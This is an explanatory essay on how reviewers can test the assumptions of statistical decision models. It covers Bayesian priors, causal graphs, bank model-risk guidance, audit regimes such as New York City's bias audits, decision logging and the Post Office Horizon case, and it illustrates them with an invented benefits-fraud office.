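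Software can make a passed check look like stronger evidence than it is. Penn's package reports five measures of conflict between the prior and the data, but all five depend on how far apart the two are relative to their spreads, and Penn warns that they are not five independent pieces of evidence.

Some methods automatically borrow less when the old and new results differ. In a mixture prior, the sponsor might give a 50% probability to the earlier trial applying in full and 50% to the uniform prior. After 8 responders in 20, the probability that the earlier trial applies falls only to 48%, again because the new trial is so small. After 40 in 100, it would fall to about 10%.

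With the 20 patients, this mixture gives a mean response of 48%, so the drug fails. A fixed weight of 0.5 gave 54%, so the drug succeeded. The two methods use "0.5" for different things. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) points out that the weight in such a mixture does not directly show how much the analysis borrows. A reviewer who finds a weight in a protocol should ask for the effective sample size and the resulting estimates before judging it.

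### Sceptics, enthusiasts and the range between them

A sceptical prior assigns a low probability to large benefits. The FDA says using one is not standard practice but could make sense if, for instance, several closely related drugs have already failed. As a default, Gelman recommends a prior centred on zero, which assumes that most effects are small, over one centred on harm, which assumes that the drug probably makes patients worse. Statisticians often pair a sceptical prior with an enthusiastic one, and if both lead to the same conclusion, the choice between them matters less.

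For the benefits office, it is less clear which prior counts as sceptical, because a low fraud prior expresses doubt about the accusation and a high one expresses doubt about the claimant. Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the company that wants approval. By analogy, the benefits office would bear the burden when it wants to investigate someone. This favours the low prior, but on grounds of fairness rather than evidence about fraud.

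Sensitivity analysis extends the idea to a range of priors. The FDA expects sponsors to plan it in advance and to report the results under different degrees of borrowing. The range needs as much scrutiny as the prior. A sponsor that tried weights from 0.4 to 0.6 could truthfully report that its conclusion held throughout, and a reader would never learn that the conclusion switches at 0.2. Reporting the switching point itself is more informative and lets reviewers argue about which side of it is more plausible.

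### The industry's complaint

*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that drug companies generally welcomed the guidance but objected to its documentation requirements. The trade group PhRMA argued that sponsors should not have to document a noninformative prior, one that uses no outside information, as fully as an informative one, because there is less to justify. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization warned that the requirements could push sponsors away from Bayesian methods even where they suit the problem better. It wants Bayesian trials to require no more documentation than conventional ones.

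PhRMA has a fair point about the uniform prior in the example, which carries as much information as two patients. The point is weaker as a general rule. The FDA notes that a supposedly neutral prior can have a large effect when the data contain little information about some part of the model. The drug company EMD Serono asked for tiers of documentation, which seems a good compromise if the tier depends on the prior's share of the total information. In the example, that share ranges from 9% at weight 0 to 84% at full weight.

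The American Academy of Pediatrics asked the FDA to make clear that adult data may be relevant to teenagers but much less so to small children. Treating all children as one group saves a sponsor some work, but it hides an assumption that a paediatrician would question.

### Checking the fraud prior

A benefits office can run a prior predictive check with numbers it already has. A 6% prior implies about 1,420 mismatches in 10,000 claims. If the office sees only 1,150, the difference of 270 is more than the several dozen that chance would explain, so something in the model is wrong.

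But the check does not show which part is wrong. Two repairs fit the count equally well:

| | Lower the prior | Lower the honest mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud prior | 2.1% | 6% |
| Mismatches among honest claims | 10% | 7.1% |
| Expected mismatches in 10,000 claims | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Probability of fraud given a mismatch | 15% | 42% |
| Referral at the 30% threshold | No | Yes |

An office that blames the prior will stop referring people for a mismatch alone, but one that blames the mismatch rate will not. For drug trials, Gelman and colleagues argue that reviewers should scrutinise the data model as closely as the prior and be ready to revise either.

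Later outcomes can help show which of the two repairs is right. The office investigates 200 mismatched claims thoroughly, choosing them at random rather than picking the most suspicious. It should find about 30 frauds if the first repair is right and about 83 if the second is. The investigations have to determine whether each claim was actually fraudulent, rather than rely on a proxy such as the staff refusals in DWP's advances model.

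A reviewer can make the same comparison for any posterior. Of the claims that a model gives a 15% probability of fraud, about 15% should turn out to be fraudulent. If only 5% are, the office knows that the model is wrong, but again not whether the error is in the prior, the likelihood ratio or the graph.

### What a graph rules out

A reviewer tests a graph mainly by checking its missing arrows. Each one implies that two variables are unrelated, either outright or once certain other variables are known. Statisticians call these implied conditional independences.

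The office explains why women have more mismatches than men with a graph in which sex influences work pattern and work pattern influences mismatches, with no other route between sex and mismatches. If the graph is right, women and men with the same work pattern should have mismatches equally often.

The reviewer draws a random sample of 1,000 irregular workers, 600 women and 400 men, and finds 530 mismatches. If the graph is right, about 318 of them should belong to women and 212 to men. The actual numbers are 342 and 188, or 57% of the women and 47% of the men. A chi-squared test adds up the squared gaps, each divided by the expected number, over the four groups (women and men, with and without a mismatch):

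24² ÷ 318 + 24² ÷ 282 + 24² ÷ 212 + 24² ÷ 188 ≈ 9.6

If the graph were right, a total this large would turn up only about once in 500 samples, so the reviewer can reject the graph. Sex and mismatches must be connected in some way other than through work pattern, perhaps through childcare payments that the tax records treat differently. This would matter in court, because the office could no longer argue that work pattern accounts for the whole disparity.

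Passing the test would have been weaker evidence than failing it, because a wrong graph can pass when the sample is small. With a tenth as many workers and the same percentages, the total would be about 1, and chance alone produces a total at least that large about a third of the time. When a reviewer runs many tests, even a correct graph is likely to fail some. The average published health graph has 12 variables and 29 arrows, which leaves 37 pairs without an arrow. If a reviewer tested each of those pairs at a 5% threshold, a perfectly correct graph would fail about two of the 37 tests on average.

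A specifier can also easily make a graph untestable by drawing an arrow between every pair of variables. Such a graph rules nothing out, so no dataset can refute it. Reviewers should be wary of a specifier who responds to each failed test by adding an arrow. Each addition may be justified, but it also makes the graph harder to refute.

### Negative controls and hidden causes

Suppose the office offers advice sessions on how to report income. Afterwards, 6% of attendees have a mismatch, compared with 12% of non-attendees. The office draws an arrow from advice to mismatches and proposes to expand the scheme. But well-organised people may be more likely both to attend and to report correctly, which would make good organisation a hidden common cause.

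A negative control can expose this. It is an outcome that the hidden cause would affect but the supposed cause could not, such as mismatches in the month before the session. If 12% of the people who later stayed away had a mismatch that month, compared with 7% of those who later attended, the people who stayed away were already 1.7 times as likely to have one before anyone received advice. The sessions would therefore explain little of a ratio of 2.

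HMRC's payroll check in its travel-data exercise could have served as a similar test. If the travel data recorded emigration, people still working in the UK should rarely have appeared among the suspected emigrants, so the matches that staff removed were also evidence that the data recorded something else.

Without a good negative control, a reviewer can still calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele derived a limit on the ratio that a hidden cause can produce by itself:

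largest ratio = (p × q) ÷ (p + q − 1)

Here p is how many times more common the hidden cause is in one group than in the other, and q is how many times it multiplies the risk of a mismatch. If a disorganised home life were twice as common among people who skipped the session and doubled the risk of a mismatch, it could produce a ratio of at most 1.33. To explain the whole ratio of 2, p and q would both have to be about 3.4, or one of them would have to be higher.

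The formula shows how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be, but people who know the claimants have to judge whether a cause that strong could be missing from the office's records. Advice sessions could well be such a cause. If the original ratio had been 10, p and q would both have to be about 19.5, and the worry about an unrecorded cause would be much easier to dismiss.

### One dataset, two policies

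Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell from the records which graph is correct, and the office has to act anyway. Of its 10,000 claims, 2,000 have a late income report, and 600 of these have a mismatch. Of the 8,000 claims with on-time reports, 540 have a mismatch.

In one explanation, late reporting causes mismatches because the income is recorded in the wrong month, so the graph has an arrow from lateness to mismatch. In the other, a mismatch locks the claimant's online account until staff clear it, which makes the report late, so the arrow runs from mismatch to lateness.

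Both graphs reproduce the data exactly. Under the first, 20% of claims are late and 30% of late claims have a mismatch, so 6% of all claims are late and have a mismatch. Under the second, 11.4% of claims have a mismatch and 52.6% of those are late, which also gives 6%. The graphs also agree on the share of claims in every other combination. They are Markov equivalent, like the three stories about irregular work.

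But they imply different policies. Suppose a text message costs £1 per claim and reliably gets people to report on time, and each mismatch costs the office £50 in staff time.

| | Lateness causes mismatches | Mismatches cause lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches after reminders | 675 | 1,140 |
| Net result of sending reminders | £13,250 saved | £10,000 lost |
| Late reports if the office stops locking accounts | 2,000 | about 1,580 |
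| Better policy | Send reminders | Stop locking accounts |

A reviewer who tested only how well the model fits would approve either graph. Dates might be enough to choose between them, if they show whether the reports were already late when the mismatches appeared. Otherwise, the office can send reminders to a random half of claimants. If lateness causes mismatches, it should see about 338 mismatches among the 5,000 people who got a reminder and 570 among the 5,000 who did not. If mismatches cause lateness, it should see about 570 in each group. Sending reminders to everyone and watching the total would give much weaker evidence, because a new payroll feed could reduce mismatches in the same month.

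Until the office runs such a trial, a reviewer can report only that the direction is unresolved and that the policy depends on it. The table groups this section's assumptions by what a reviewer can do about them.

| Assumption | What can settle it | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The share of claims that are fraudulent | Data can refute it | Investigate a random sample |
| How often honest and fraudulent claims show a mismatch | Data can refute it | Use the same sample |
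| Sex affects mismatches only through work pattern | Data can refute it | Compare women and men with the same work pattern |
| Late reporting causes mismatches, not the reverse | Dates or an experiment can refute it, but more records of the same kind cannot | Look for dates, or send reminders to a random half |
| No hidden cause explains the benefit of advice sessions | Usually only a stress test, though a negative control can sometimes refute it | Calculate how strong the hidden cause would have to be |
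| How much weight an earlier trial deserves | Only a stress test, unless the new trial is large | Find the weight at which the conclusion changes |
| Staff refusals are a good proxy for fraud | Only a stress test, unless someone establishes the truth independently | Vary the assumed share of honest people among those refused |
| How sure the posterior must be before a drug succeeds | A normative decision | Show how many errors of each kind follow |
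| Referral when the probability of fraud exceeds 30% | A normative decision | Show how many honest claimants face investigation |
| Whether sex may influence referrals through work pattern | A normative decision | Measure the disparity and identify who approved it |

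## The independence, access and power of reviewers

A reviewer who checks a fraud prior against a random sample needs access to the sample, enough statistical knowledge to interpret it and no reason to hide an unwelcome result. Someone must then act on the result. US bank supervisors call a review that meets these conditions "effective challenge" and have described it in unusual detail. Their guidance covers banks' models in general, including those that value assets or forecast losses, so only part of it concerns decisions about individual borrowers.

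### Effective challenge

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint guidance. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. In that letter, the Federal Reserve described effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

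The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017 with small changes. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) explains what each condition involves. Reviewers, whom banks call validators, should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it is judged valid. They need to understand both the modelling and the line of business. They also need explicit authority to challenge developers and a manager senior enough to get problems fixed. One sign of their influence is a record of models that the bank changed because of validation.

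If a validator finds significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should bar its use or allow it only under very tight limits until developers fix the problems, and reject it if they cannot (OCC, 2011). The OCC also wanted the staff who control model risk to have authority to restrict a model's use.

Validators should examine assumptions as well as results. Under the 2011 guidance, they assess the key assumptions and the choice of variables, compare the model with alternative theories, and check how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. In the invented benefits office, raising the fraud prior from 5.0% to 5.2% increases referrals from none to about 1,360 per 10,000 claims. A validator would have good reason to call that model unstable and ask for a better estimate of the prior before anyone used the model.

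The agencies warned banks not to rely on challenges from a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Suppose a bank's model makes 40 mistaken approvals and 40 mistaken refusals, and the lending team earns bonuses for volume. If the team contests 30 of the refusals but only 5 of the approvals, and the bank corrects only those, 35 mistaken approvals and 10 mistaken refusals remain. In a benefits office, users could have the opposite bias, because investigators judged by how much fraud they find have little reason to question a high prior probability of fraud.

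A reviewer can be expert and independent but have little influence. Parliament funds Britain's National Audit Office, which has a legal right to see government documents but cannot halt a programme. It published its findings on HMRC's travel-data exercise after HMRC had suspended payments to thousands of eligible claimants. The review panel in an earthquake study starts work much earlier, but it also leaves the final decision to the regulator.

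### The 2026 rewrite

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 text with much shorter guidance, known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge, which now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It omits most of the earlier detail on how to achieve this.

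| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Validators assess key assumptions, measure their effect on outputs and compare alternative theories | Validators assess and document assumptions, but for some models benchmarking may be more practical than evaluating the theory |
| Expert judgement | Validators examine the logic and information behind it | Validators assess and document it, and comparing predictions with outcomes helps to test its quality |
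| Vendor models | Banks should require evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the model, and a clear statement of its assumptions | Banks should seek to understand the design and the data, but may not receive the code, data or method |
| Internal audit | Auditors check the validators' objectivity, competence and standing, and report to the board | Where a bank uses internal audit, its role is generally to judge whether the practices are rigorous and effective |
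| Timing | Use before full validation is a documented exception with extra controls | Validation generally comes first, but an urgent business need may justify using the model before it is complete |

The change on assumptions could matter most for opaque models. Benchmarking compares a model's outputs with those of other models, so it cannot distinguish causal graphs that make the same predictions, such as the benefits office's two graphs for late income reports.

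The agencies also narrowed their definition of a model to a "complex quantitative method" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The 2011 definition explicitly covered methods whose inputs were entirely expert judgement, if the output was a number. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, and rule-based software that applies no such theory. A bank that built a points score from its investigators' experience, as DUO did for Dutch student grants, might now argue that it had no model to validate.

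The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A chatbot that recommended which loans to approve would not be covered. A conventional credit model whose prior came from a chatbot presumably would be, since the exclusion depends on the type of model, not the source of its assumptions. The agencies tell banks to use their existing risk management to determine the controls for anything excluded.

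The new text is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC's earlier version generally exempted only FDIC-supervised banks with less than $1 billion. The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the legal change is smaller than it sounds.

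In practice, people seem to have treated the 2011 text as a rulebook. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, cites industry feedback and OCC comments that the old guidance was applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. This is the best argument for the rewrite. A bank with a few simple models may gain little from a full annual validation by a separate team. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that a practice that works at one bank may be inappropriate at another. A separate validation team also does not guarantee a critical review, and even in 2011 the agencies wrote that independence was "not an end in itself".

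The argument against the rewrite is that reviewers inside a bank get much of their influence from the regulator. A validator facing an impatient manager could once point to a passage saying that the bank should not use a seriously deficient model. The new text offers only general principles, and the manager can read in it that ignoring them will not in itself bring criticism. The agencies now say, correctly, that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure, but structure affects how rigorous reviewers dare to be.

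Borrowers get little attention in either text. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and bases the level of oversight partly on how much a model matters to the bank's business. A model that wrongly refuses 500 small loans may hardly matter to a large bank, even though it matters a great deal to the applicants. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Fair-lending law still protects applicants, but it doesn't require a bank to have a validator with the authority to stop a model from being used.

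On balance, dropping fixed validation cycles for small banks looks sensible. Weakening the advice on independence is harder to justify, since giving reviewers a separate manager and a right to object costs a bank little. Leaving out generative AI makes sense only as a temporary measure. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI.

### Three other designs

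Canada, the European Union and New York City have each written review requirements specifically for automated decisions. The EU has two procedures, so the table lists four.

| Design | Who appoints and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | Who can stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian peer review | The department that will use the system | What the department provides, which can include a vendor's software | The department or, for the highest-impact systems, the Treasury Board |
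| EU internal control | No outside reviewer, since the provider assesses its own system | Everything the provider has | The provider, and national authorities after launch |
| EU notified body | The provider, choosing from bodies that a national authority has approved | Documents and datasets, and the trained model if other checks are not enough | The notified body, by refusing a certificate, and national authorities |
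| New York City bias audit | The employer or the tool's vendor | Mainly selection rates or scores by sex and race | The city can penalise use without an audit, but no audit result bars a tool |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to software that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions. The department first fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I systems need no peer review. At Levels II and III, the department can consult one qualified reviewer, such as an academic, an expert from another public body or a contractor. At Level IV, it must consult at least two reviewers or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

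The best feature of the Canadian design is that the department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes live, so critics can object before anyone is harmed. Departments must also keep the right to have outsiders examine proprietary software. A similar right would have spared some American defendants a court fight over DNA programs. But a department's own answers determine whether its system needs a review at all, and the reviewers cannot veto a launch. The directive also does not require reviewers to test a causal graph or a prior. A department might ask a statistician to challenge its choice of target, or it might ask mostly about data security.

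Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market or into service. High-risk systems include those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits or their creditworthiness. For these, the provider checks its own management procedures and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. A public authority that builds its own system counts as the provider, so if the invented benefits office were in the EU, it would assess its own system.

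A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such assessments. Some biometric systems and much medical software need one. The body must be independent of the provider, although the provider chooses and pays it. It can demand the training and test data and, after exhausting other reasonable means, ask for the trained model. It can keep a system off the market by withholding the certificate, so it has more direct power than a Canadian peer reviewer.

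The EU AI Act also comes closest to covering causal assumptions. Providers of high-risk systems must address the assumptions they make about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent", and record the reasoning behind their main design choices. A benefits agency that trained a fraud model on its staff's decisions to refuse claims would have to acknowledge that it was treating refusal as a measure of fraud. However, the Act does not require anyone to draw a causal graph or compare it with an alternative. For benefits and credit systems, nobody outside the provider has to check the stated assumptions before launch.

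### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio:

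impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies have used, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and go on using the tool without breaking that law.

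Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose another 60 people applied without giving their sex. If all 60 were women whom the tool rejected, women's selection rate would be 40 in 160, or 25%, and the ratio would fall to 0.5. If they were all women whom it advanced, the rate would be 62.5%, higher than the men's. In either case, the audit would still report 0.8 and note that it had left out 60 people.

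For tools that score candidates, auditors compare how often each group scores above the median, even if employers use a very different cut-off. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 150 are men and 50 are women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.33.

### What researchers and the state found

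Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software counts as a covered tool. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it, which is the problem the title refers to.

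Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, whereas an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the tool, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had erased the earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address.

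The results depend on whether one counts ratios or audits. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be right, since each audit reports many ratios. If an audit contained 18 independent ratios and each had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one being below 0.8 would be 52%.

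In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If these applicants instead had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% could still be below 0.8.

Some audits contained hardly any evidence about the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little data from real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Real data may come from other employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and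 code for others to check.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified very little non-compliance, whereas the state's auditors found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

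The city relied mainly on complaints, but *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city received only two in two years. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, most never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Rejected applicants would also find it hard to know that a tool had treated them unfairly, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that violations are rare.

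The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt have a commercial interest in stronger enforcement, because they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected.

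Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still cover only a tool's outputs. As with Berkeley's admissions gap, auditors could not tell from a ratio of 0.8 whether a tool penalises women directly or rewards experience that more men have. They also could not tell from the ratio what the tool was trained to predict. A tool trained to predict which candidates past managers liked could select men and women at equal rates and still be useless at predicting who would do the job well.

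The law has still put numbers from many employers and vendors in public view, which let outsiders compare them and find the flaws. The Canadian and EU designs might not achieve this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old audits. These changes would be cheap and would make poor audits much easier to notice.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

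In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators assess the safety of general-purpose AI models, not decisions about benefits or credit, but they can see much more than New York's auditors can. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the nonprofit METR, which publishes its own results. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Transluce, one of the four, describes its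 terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. None of the terms it lists would allow Transluce to block a release. Apollo Research, another of the four, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits of that work publicly an essential part of the agreement.

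## What decision logs record and how they are reviewed

A decision log records a model's inputs, version and output, and the action taken, for each case. Even a reviewer who works inside the organisation can check only the decisions that somebody recorded. The log's value depends on what the office records, who can alter it and how reviewers choose the cases they read.

### Reconstructing one referral

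Suppose the benefits office's model gives a claim a 15% probability of fraud, and a caseworker refers it for investigation anyway. The investigation finds no fraud. A year later the claimant complains, and a reviewer has to work out what went wrong.

The reviewer cannot tell from the 15% alone which prior and likelihood ratio produced it. It could come from a prior of 10% and a ratio of 1.6, which the office uses for irregular workers under its newer graph, or from a prior of 2.2% and a ratio of 8 under the old graph, which ignored work pattern. The reviewer needs at least the following entries.

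| Entry | In this case | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood that day | Income mismatch, irregular work | Whether the data were wrong |
| Graph version | Version 2, with an arrow from irregular work to mismatch | Whether the model allowed for an innocent explanation |
| Prior and likelihood ratio, with versions | 10% and 1.6 | Which assumption produced the score |
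| Threshold | 30% | Whether the recommendation followed from the score |
| Output | 15%, do not refer | Whether the software calculated correctly |
| Human action and reason | Referred, "missed two appointments" | Whether the caseworker had good grounds to override the model |
| How the claim was selected | Routine scoring, not a random check | How far the case represents other claims |
| Later outcome | No fraud found | Whether scores like this one are accurate |

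With these values, the reviewer can redo the calculation. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio of 1.6 gives a posterior probability of 15%, which is below the threshold. The model recommended no referral, so the reviewer should look at the caseworker's reason.

The log has to record the inputs the model used on the day of the decision. If a claimant's employer has since corrected the payroll record, a rerun on today's data will show no mismatch, and the reviewer may wrongly blame the software. The office also has to log the claims it does not refer for investigation, or nobody will be able to count the frauds it missed.

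### Decisions made before the first claim

A version number identifies the causal graph but doesn't record why someone drew it that way. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue that organisations should keep records of the whole process, from the first proposal to the last audit. They borrow the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how a public body reached its decision rather than whether the decision was right.

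| Stage | Examples of records |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, impact assessments, contracts with suppliers |
| Model building | Sources of data, proxies chosen and why, methods tried and dropped, test results |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, what staff saw on screen, the action taken and its consequences |
| Investigation | Audits and their findings, disclosures, who opened the records and when |

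Nearly everything a reviewer needs to reconstruct the referral comes from the decision-making stage, but the prior and the use of staff refusals as a proxy for fraud are chosen during model building. A log of individual cases would also have been a poor guide to HMRC's travel-data exercise. It could have shown that staff were suspending payments without an early payroll check, but not why, because the reason went back to a workshop held months before.

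Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. They also warn against recording everything, because large logs endanger privacy and a reviewer may be unable to find the relevant entries. They think a record should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will need it. This test is sensible, but it leaves the organisation to judge what is relevant, and it may not realise that an assumption will matter until someone challenges it.

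### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act will make some of this compulsory. Its duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponed duties include documenting assumptions about what the data measure.

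Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt from the logging duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore remain exempt indefinitely, while a benefits agency that did the same would have less than three years to comply.

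| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks, major changes and monitoring |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, monitor the system, and tell people that it helps decide their case |

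The text of the first duty, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, lists detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For a benefits model, the article does not mention a prior, a threshold or a graph. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each prediction and giving every dataset and every model-building run a unique identifier. That would cover most of the version numbers in the benefits office's log.

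The caseworker's part is easier to miss. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions are not enough for compliance, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the referral above, the caseworker overrode the model when it was right. An automatic log would contain the reason for the override only if the software prompted the caseworker to enter it.

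The retention rules, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, require organisations to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this. Six months is short, because a claimant who complains after a year could find that the office has deleted the evidence. A benefits office should keep its logs at least until the deadline for appeals has passed. Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control, so an office whose supplier stores the logs needs a contract that lets it retrieve them.

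### Post Office Horizon

In the British Post Office scandal, the accuser and its supplier controlled the records. From around 2000, branches kept their accounts on Horizon, accounting software built by Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall, and courts convicted hundreds of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. Horizon was not a decision-support model, but the Post Office used its records to decide whom to pursue.

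The Post Office attributed shortfalls to dishonesty or carelessness and left out software bugs as a possible cause. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court judge found a material risk that bugs had caused shortfalls. According to a Post Office board paper summarising the judgment, Fujitsu could also edit branch data remotely, under controls the judge considered "inadequate". A shortfall in the records was therefore weaker evidence of theft than the Post Office assumed, just as a mismatch is weaker evidence against an irregular worker.

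Fujitsu and the Post Office generally did not tell subpostmasters about known bugs in Horizon, according to the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026). The Post Office's expert witness nevertheless counted subpostmasters' inspection of their own accounts as one of Horizon's most important safeguards. The judge rejected this because Horizon itself had produced those accounts. An expert on the other side pointed out that inspection works only if the person already suspects a problem and knows which source to trust.

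*Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) addresses how Fujitsu supplied fuller audit records to the Post Office through "Audit Record Queries". Fujitsu's closing submissions to the inquiry (Fujitsu, 2024) included a topic on "failings" in relation to this data. English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

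Someone outside the two organisations should have been able to detect edits, and the accused should have been able to see the records. Cryptography can help outsiders detect edits.

### A fingerprint in every record

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose a log that ties each decision to a causal graph published in advance. They want to stop a lender from choosing a flattering explanation after someone accuses it of discrimination. The system works in five steps:

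1. The lender publishes a numbered version of its graph and labels each pathway from a protected trait as admissible or barred.
2. Software turns the graph into a hash, a short code that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single arrow produces a completely different code.
3. For each application, the software creates a record with the inputs, the prediction, each pathway's contribution, an explanation, the time, the model and policy versions, and the graph's fingerprint. The lender signs it digitally.
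4. The software hashes the records in groups of 32, then hashes those hashes in groups of 32, and continues until one code remains. This structure is a hash tree, and the last code is its root. The lender signs each root and links it to the previous one.
5. An auditor who has the root can check that a given record belongs to the tree without downloading all the others.

If the lender later edits a record, the record's hash changes and no longer produces the same root. This protects an applicant only if someone outside the lender already holds the root. A lender that kept every copy could edit the record, rebuild the tree and sign it again. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume an honest issuer, so the Horizon problem remains unless a regulator or other outsider receives each root as soon as the lender creates it.

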